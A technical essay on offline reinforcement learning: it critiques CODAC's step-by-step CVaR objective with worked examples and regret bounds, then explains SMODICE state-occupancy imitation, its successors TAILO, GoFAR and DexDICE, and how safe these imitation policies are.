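The main theoretical objection to CODAC is that it may maximise the wrong quantity. A user who asks for a good CVaR usually wants a high average return over the worst whole episodes, measured from the start. CODAC instead applies CVaR at each state to the remaining return. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) names CODAC and ORAAC as methods that work this way, and cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that doing so can produce a policy that is not optimal when risk is measured from the start of the episode.

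A small example at the 75% level shows the problem. Half of all episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the policy chooses between a guaranteed return of 10 and a coin flip between returns of 8 and 30.

At the moment of choice, the worst 75% of the coin flip consists of all the 8s and half of the 30s:

(0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 15.3

This beats the sure 10, so a step-by-step policy takes the flip. From the start, however, the worst 75% of episodes includes all the zeros, which leaves room for only half of the episodes that reach the choice:

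- coin flip: (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 8)/0.75 = 2.67
- sure 10: (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 3.33

The sure 10 is now better. The zeros already make up two thirds of the bad outcomes that count, so the policy should choose based on the worst 50% of the remaining outcomes instead of the worst 75%. The right level depends on what could have happened earlier, but measuring risk step by step keeps the level fixed.

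Step-by-step risk can disagree with nested risk, which one might suggest CODAC optimises instead. Nested risk works backwards from the end, applying CVaR to a quantity that already contains the CVaR of later steps. It does favour the flip in the example above. But suppose a policy chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 20 unless two successive coin flips are both tails. At the 50% level, the gamble's overall return has a CVaR of 10, so step-by-step risk favours the gamble. Nested risk values the gamble at 20 after a first head and 0 after a first tail. The worse half of those values is 0, so nested risk favours the sure 5.

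Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, cite Lim and Malik for the general conclusion that risk-sensitive distributional methods of this kind are optimal for neither whole-episode nor nested risk. This conclusion applies to how CODAC uses a given policy's return distribution to choose a better policy. It doesn't undermine CODAC's lower bound, which concerns the distribution itself.

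### Remembering the reward so far

Optimising CVaR over a whole episode requires a policy that takes account of the past. If two robots reach the same junction, but one has already lost 40 and the other has lost nothing, the best action may differ between them. As Muni and colleagues explain, Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the policy needs only the current state and the reward accumulated so far.

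The reason is that CVaR at level ξ equals the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

b − (average shortfall of the return below b)/ξ

For a fixed b, the policy only has to minimise the average shortfall, and the only information it needs for that is how far it still is from b. In the earlier example with b = 10, taking the sure 10 gives an average shortfall of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Taking the flip adds 0.25 × 2 for the episodes that end with 8, which makes 5.5, so the objective correctly favours the sure 10.

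Bastani, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result from CVaR to every weighted average of quantiles. They showed that any policy that uses the full history can be matched by one that uses only the state and the accumulated reward. They also showed that rounding the accumulated reward keeps the number of states finite, and that the resulting loss in performance can be made as small as desired by rounding finely enough.

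Their algorithm learns through exploration. It is optimistic: where data are thin, it assumes some chance of reaching an ideal state with the maximum reward, which encourages it to go and look. They bound its regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one during learning. With high probability, over K episodes of T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

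4T^(3/2) × L × |S| × √(5|S||A|K × log(4|S||A|K/δ))

where |S| and |A| count the states and actions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor L is 1 for the mean and 1/ξ for CVaR, so the bound is ten times larger at the 10% level. Because the total grows only with √K (up to the logarithm), the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

They tested the algorithm on a small frozen lake with four paths that differ in reward and in the chance of falling through the ice. The path with the highest mean reward gives 6 with probability 0.729, while the path with the highest CVaR at the 33% level gives 4 with probability 0.81. At that level, the algorithm converged to the second path within 40 episodes, but a standard method that maximises the mean did not converge to it.

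*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) has since improved the dependence on the risk level ξ for a related algorithm. The main term of the new bound grows with 1/√ξ, so going from optimising the mean to optimising the worst 10% of outcomes multiplies it by about 3.2 instead of 10. This matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

This answers the objection in principle but doesn't fix CODAC. Both regret bounds cover finite problems in which the policy can explore. In offline learning, optimism about sparse data is the mistake that CODAC's penalty is meant to prevent.

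### Later offline methods

Moghimi and Ku optimise whole-episode risk in the offline setting, and they know of no earlier method that did so. Their policy's inputs include the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor. Every 500 training steps, the method updates its thresholds using the critic's estimate of the return distribution at the start of an episode. Their strongest version builds on TD3BC, a standard offline method that adds a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's objective.

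They reran CODAC from its original code with default settings and did not reprint its published scores. The risk-sensitive methods maximised a mixture of the mean and CVaR. These are the average scores over the worst outcomes (10% for a simulated HIV treatment, 20% for the robots with random penalties), on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Task | CODAC | TD3BC, mean only | TD3BC, whole-episode risk |
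|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 10.94 | 37.33 | 43.73 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 14.24 | 43.16 | 38.55 |
| Hopper, medium | 26.28 | 56.62 | 43.43 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3.25 | 69.81 | 81.89 |

The whole-episode method beats CODAC everywhere, but so does plain TD3BC, which ignores risk. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, adding the whole-episode objective made the worst outcomes worse. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that part of their method's lead comes from the stronger base method. A second version of their method, built on a weaker base, scored 10.28 on HIV treatment, about the same as CODAC.

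The default settings may also have hurt CODAC. Its mean score on Walker2d medium was 5.65, which corresponds to a raw return of about 85. Ma and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each dataset, reported 1,121 for CODAC-CVaR. In a simulated trading task, CODAC matched the whole-episode method on the worst 20% of outcomes when the data came from an expert's training, though the two methods' mean returns differed.

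Another of Moghimi and Ku's experiments tests the objection more directly, although it uses online learning. They trained two versions of the same base method on the trading task, one with whole-episode risk and the other with step-by-step risk. The step-by-step version was more conservative and had a lower average return.

CODAC also did badly in the worst cases when Fukazawa and colleagues reran it for their comparison with RAMAC. Its returns over the worst 10% of episodes were −43.88 on Walker2d medium-expert and −150.92 on Hopper medium-expert, against 573.22 and 800.64 for RAMAC. In a separate evaluation at a fixed point in training, CODAC did better than RAMAC over the worst 10% of episodes on Walker2d medium-replay, with a return of −36.56 against −309.70. But its mean return there was only 26.39, against 383.87 for RAMAC, so the robot was barely walking and had little return to lose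 in bad episodes.

RAMAC's lead doesn't support the objection, because RAMAC also applies CVaR step by step. It differs from CODAC mainly in using a generative policy, which can represent several distinct ways of acting, and in using cloning instead of a penalty on the critic. Fukazawa and colleagues also trained RAMAC with each part of its objective removed. On Walker2d medium-replay, cloning alone gave a mean of 617.3 and a worst-10% return of −95.6. Adding CVaR lowered the mean to 585.9 and raised the worst-10% return to 128.3. With CVaR alone, the mean was −14.4, and 63% of the policy's actions were out of distribution.

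## SMODICE: imitating an expert by matching the states it visits

CODAC needs a reward for every recorded step, and many datasets have none. SMODICE (State Matching Offline DIstribution Correction Estimation) instead uses a short record of an expert, sometimes just a single run. The record lists only the states the expert passed through, so it could come from a machine with a different body. A second, larger dataset of unknown quality contains both states and actions, and shows what the learner's own actions do.

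### State occupancy

The state occupancy d(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state at step t is s), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an expert robot starts in a corridor, reaches a doorway after one step and a charging station after two, and stays there. The occupancies of the corridor, doorway and charging station are then 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81.

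SMODICE looks for the policy whose occupancy dπ is closest to the expert's occupancy dE, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(dπ, dE) = Σ dπ(s) × log(dπ(s)/dE(s))

The divergence is zero if the policy and the expert spend the same share of time in each state, and positive otherwise. A policy that spends 0.6 of its time in the corridor, 0.3 in the doorway and 0.1 at the station has a divergence of 1.20 from the expert.

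The formula contains no actions or rewards, so the learner can use any actions in the dataset that produce the expert's states. The dataset must therefore cover every state that the expert visits. CODAC's lower bound had a stronger requirement, that the dataset contain every action in every recorded state. But SMODICE's last step copies recorded actions, so in practice the dataset must also contain actions that lead from one expert state to the next.

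### Turning the match into a reward

Measuring the divergence directly would mean running the policy. Ma and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound that involves the dataset's occupancy, dO:

KL(dπ(s), dE(s)) ≤ average over dπ of log(dO(s)/dE(s)) + KL(dπ(s, a), dO(s, a))

To derive it, multiply and divide by dO(s) inside the logarithm. This splits the divergence into the first term and the divergence between dπ(s) and dO(s). Comparing states and actions together can only make that second divergence larger, which gives the bound. Minimising the bound is the same as maximising

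average over dπ of R(s) − KL(dπ(s, a), dO(s, a)), where R(s) = log(dE(s)/dO(s))

R acts as a reward, and the KL term is a penalty for leaving the data. If the dataset's shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are:

| State | Dataset share | Expert share | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| Doorway | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| Charging station | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 |

The expert spends equal time in the corridor and the doorway, but the corridor has the lower reward because the dataset overrepresents it more.

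Frequencies can't be counted when states are continuous, so SMODICE trains a classifier to tell expert states from dataset states. The ideal classifier outputs c = dE/(dE + dO), a standard result that the survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives for the same kind of comparison. The reward is log(c/(1 − c)). For the charging station, c is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, so the reward is again 2.08. Ma and colleagues print dO in the numerator of c instead. This must be a misprint, because it would reverse the sign of every reward and send the robot back to the corridor.

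The KL penalty can be numerically unstable because its solution involves exponentials. Ma and colleagues therefore allow other f-divergences, which have the form

D(p, q) = Σ q(x) × f(p(x)/q(x))

for a convex function f. KL has f(x) = x log x. The bound still holds for any f-divergence that is at least as large as KL. In many of their experiments, however, they use f(x) = ½(x − 1)², which is half the chi-squared divergence and can be smaller. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.32, while KL is 0.37. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, pointed out this gap. When they restored the full chi-squared divergence, performance improved markedly on Walker2d and stayed about the same on their other tasks.

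### From the reward to a policy

The next step is to search over occupancies directly. A valid occupancy must balance: the time spent in each state has to equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that flows in from other states. Attaching a multiplier V(s) to each state's balance condition turns the problem into its dual, which has only V as an unknown:

minimise (1 − γ) × average of V over starting states + average over the dataset of f\*(y)

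where y = R(s) + γ × (average V of the next state) − V(s)

Here f\* is the convex conjugate of f, and f\*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x. For half chi-squared, f\*(y) = ½(y + 1)² − ½. V behaves like a value function, and y measures how much better an action is than V(s) implies. Both averages use only recorded data, so they can be computed without running the policy.

The best V also gives the weight of each recorded action, which is the ratio of its occupancy under the best policy to its occupancy in the dataset. For half chi-squared, the weight is 1 + y, or zero if that is negative. An action with y = 1.5 gets a weight of 2.5, and one with y = −2 gets zero. SMODICE then applies behaviour cloning with these weights, so it copies the useful actions and ignores the rest.

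The method trains a classifier, then V, then the policy. Ordinary actor-critic methods alternate between valuing the current policy and improving it, which lets overestimates build up in offline training. SMODICE prevents this feedback because its equation for V doesn't contain the learned policy. Yan and colleagues report that the released code trains the classifier first, then updates V and the policy together. Policy errors still can't affect V, but the policy initially learns from changing weights.

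Ma and colleagues prove an error bound for V in finite problems, but the bound is even less usable than CODAC's. It grows with 1/((1 − γ)⁴D²), where D is the dataset share of the rarest state-action pair. If the dataset lacks any of these pairs, the bound is infinite, even though the method needs only the expert's states. In the three-state example, with two equally common actions per state, guaranteeing an error in V below 1 with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ samples of each action in each state.

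### Learning from examples of success

A user may have no expert run, only examples of the finished job, such as a kettle in the right place. Ma and colleagues show that SMODICE can use these examples without modification. They derive a lower bound on the objective of reaching success states with high probability, and this bound is highest when the policy's occupancy matches the distribution of the examples. That distribution is the occupancy of an imaginary expert that teleports to a success state in one step and stays there. A real robot has to travel, so it can best approximate this expert by reaching a success state quickly and staying there. In a small grid world, SMODICE's policy had an occupancy of 0.915 at the goal and at most 0.01 anywhere else.

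The KL divergence from a teleporting expert is, strictly speaking, infinite for every policy that starts in a state the expert never visits, because the expert's occupancy there is zero. But a classifier that never outputs exactly zero keeps the rewards finite.

### Experiments

Ma and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds. They used the same settings for SMODICE throughout, except for the choice of divergence. They found that they could choose the divergence offline by checking whether the cloning loss jumps early in training. This is a practical advantage over CODAC, whose settings they had tuned by running the policies.

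The first experiments used a single expert run with no recorded actions. On Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, SMODICE came close to expert performance and matched DemoDICE, a similar method that also uses the expert's actions. SMODICE was the only method with stable, good results on all six tasks, which also included a kitchen robot and an ant in a maze. In the maze, it did worse than ORIL and SAIL-TD3-BC, two baselines that combine learned imitation rewards with an offline reinforcement learning method. The performance of both baselines collapsed when Ma and colleagues reversed half of the maze recordings.

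The data make the locomotion results less surprising. Each dataset mixed about a million random transitions with up to 200 expert trajectories that included the expert's actions. Expert steps made up 9% of the Walker2d data and about 16% of each of the other three datasets. SMODICE had no labels identifying these steps, but it only had to find good actions already in the data rather than work out how an expert might have moved.

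The second group used experts with different bodies: a cheetah with a torso of half the length, an ant with shortened front legs, and a simple moving point in the ant's maze. For the maze, the classifier saw only the position coordinates that the ant and the point share. These are the drops in each method's best score compared with a matching expert:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
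| SMODICE | 70.7% | 3.3% | 29.7% |
| SAIL-TD3-BC | 88.9% | 6.8% | 50.6% |
| ORIL | 91.8% | 42.2% | 72.7% |

SMODICE was the most robust on every task, but it still lost most of its performance on HalfCheetah. Yan and colleagues explain that a normal cheetah can't reach the states of the short one, so the coverage assumption fails.

For the third group, Ma and colleagues supplied 300 success states per task. SMODICE scored 100.0 on moving a kettle, 80.0 on steering a point to one of four sides, 60.3 on a microwave task and 47.3 in the ant maze. No other method solved the microwave task. The kettle task was easy because many of the recordings begin with the kettle being moved, so plain cloning can succeed. A version of DemoDICE with a states-only classifier scored 32.7 in the maze and almost zero on the other three tasks.

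### Missing steps

SMODICE's value function depends on unbroken recordings. In continuous problems a state rarely occurs twice, so its value V usually appears in only two terms of the loss, one for the step that ends in that state and one for the step that starts from it. Minimizing the loss pushes V down in the first term and up in the second. If the later step is missing, the loss keeps falling as V goes to minus infinity, and if the earlier step is missing, it keeps falling as V goes to plus infinity. Only the neural network's tendency to give similar states similar values limits this drift.

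Yan and colleagues tested this by deleting 5% to 50% of the steps in the datasets. SMODICE with the KL penalty often collapsed as V diverged. Their remedy, TAILO, has no value function. It weights each recorded action by the discounted sum of exp(αR) over the states that followed it in the recording, with α = 1.25, and then clones as before. A missing step barely changes this sum. TAILO also treats the dataset as unlabelled rather than entirely non-expert. It first finds the trajectories that look least like the expert, then uses them as the non-expert examples when training the final classifier.

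TAILO stayed largely stable in these tests and outperformed SMODICE. It also outperformed SMODICE on the four locomotion tasks when the dataset held 40 expert trajectories instead of 200. But TAILO evaluates an action only by what followed it in the same trajectory, so it needs long stretches of good behaviour in the data, whereas a value function can in principle join the start of one trajectory to the end of another.

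### Reaching goals on a real robot

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, extended the teleporting expert to tasks where the user names a new goal each time. Their method, GoFAR, gives the imaginary expert an occupancy proportional to exp(r(s, g)), where r is the reward for being in state s when the goal is g. This is never exactly zero, which avoids the infinite divergence, and it requires no demonstrations. They also prove a bound on the policy's shortfall:

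2RM/(1 − γ)² × √(log(|Π|/δ)/N)

where R is the largest reward, N the amount of data, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the probability of failure. M is the largest ratio between the best policy's occupancy and the dataset's. The bound shrinks with more data, but only if the data already cover what the best policy does.

GoFAR was tested on a real D'Claw, a three-fingered robot that turns a valve to a requested angle. After training on 400,000 recorded transitions, GoFAR finished within 10 degrees of the goal on average over three seeds. Most of the other methods didn't learn to turn the valve. The transitions were recorded while the robot took purely random actions, which is harmless with a valve but would be dangerous with a car.

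Ma and colleagues also used GoFAR to plan intermediate goals for a different robot arm in simulation. The arm's controller reached 19% of distant goals alone and 37% with the planner. If it had reached every intermediate goal, it would have reached 84% of the distant ones, so most of the remaining failures came from the controller.

### SMODICE among later methods

SMODICE is still a common baseline, though newer methods usually beat it. *PROF* (2025), which uses a language model to write reward functions, matches or outperforms a version of SMODICE whose classifier also takes actions as input. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) describes SMODICE and the similar method LobsDICE as often sensitive to the make-up of the offline data.

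Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, tested SMODICE with very little expert data. On Ant, with one expert trajectory and 100 random ones, SMODICE had a return of 86, compared with 3,673 for their method, AdaptDICE. The lack of expert data can't fully explain the low return, because DemoDICE reached 3,922 on the same data. DemoDICE learned from a labelled expert run by the same robot, including its actions, whereas SMODICE imitated an expert with a different body. On Hopper, with 10 expert trajectories and 50 random ones, SMODICE came much closer to AdaptDICE, with a return of 2,047 compared with 2,290.

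### Does imitation make the policy safe?

SMODICE trains without dangerous trial and error, but its objective includes no measure of cost or of tail risk, such as CVaR. Ma and colleagues mention safe reinforcement learning only as future work.

The policy learns to take the same risks as the expert. If the expert drives close to a drop to save time, states near the drop earn a high reward. When the classifier's only input is position, as in the maze, it also can't penalise a dangerous speed or posture.

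State occupancy also does not show how bad outcomes are spread across runs. An expert that spends 1% of every run stuck against a wall has the same occupancy there as a policy that is stuck for all of one run in every hundred. A policy could therefore match the expert's occupancy perfectly and still spend entire runs stuck.

Rare disasters also have little effect on the average reward. SMODICE's experiments use γ = 0.99, and at that value a one-step collision at step 300 in 1% of runs has an occupancy of about 0.000005. Exact KL would rule out any state that the expert never visits, but a classifier gives such a state a finite reward. If the classifier's output there is 0.001, the reward is −6.9, and the collisions lower the average reward by about 0.00003. In the earlier example, moving 0.1% of the robot's time from the corridor to the charging station raises the average by 0.004, over a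 hundred times as much.

The practical algorithm can favour risky actions because it computes each weight from the next state that occurred instead of the average over possible next states. Suppose a risky action has y = 3 half the time and y = −3 otherwise, while a safe action always has y = 0. Both average zero, so both should get a weight of 1 under half chi-squared. But the risky action's recordings get weights of 4 and 0, which average 2, so cloning favours it two to one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that using a single next state biases the training of V, but saw no harm from it. Their simulated robots move almost deterministically, though, so those tests would not expose the problem.

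*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety directly. It learns from two small sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other effective but possibly unsafe, plus a larger unlabelled dataset. Unlike SMODICE, it needs the demonstrators' actions. It matches the effective expert's occupancy while restricting the policy to state-action pairs that the safe expert might visit. The constraint doesn't limit how often the policy visits those pairs, so the policy doesn't have to be as slow as the safe expert.

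A classifier estimates which pairs are safe, with a cut-off that rejects a chosen small fraction of the safe demonstrations. Seo and colleagues prove that, if the classifier is accurate enough and safe pairs are clearly separable from unsafe ones, then with high probability a policy that obeys the constraint exactly never enters the unsafe region. The policy they train doesn't obey it exactly because, like SMODICE's, it comes from weighted cloning and gives every action some probability. Moving each action to the nearest permitted one at run time reduces the mismatch but can't always remove it.

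In simulation, DexDICE kept its average cost within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks. A variant of DemoDICE that stays close to the safe demonstrations did so on 32, but with lower returns. On a real wheeled robot trained on 114 joystick-driven runs, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 16.9 seconds on average. A policy cloned from only the safe runs succeeded eight times and took 36.0 seconds. Ten successes in ten trials are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.
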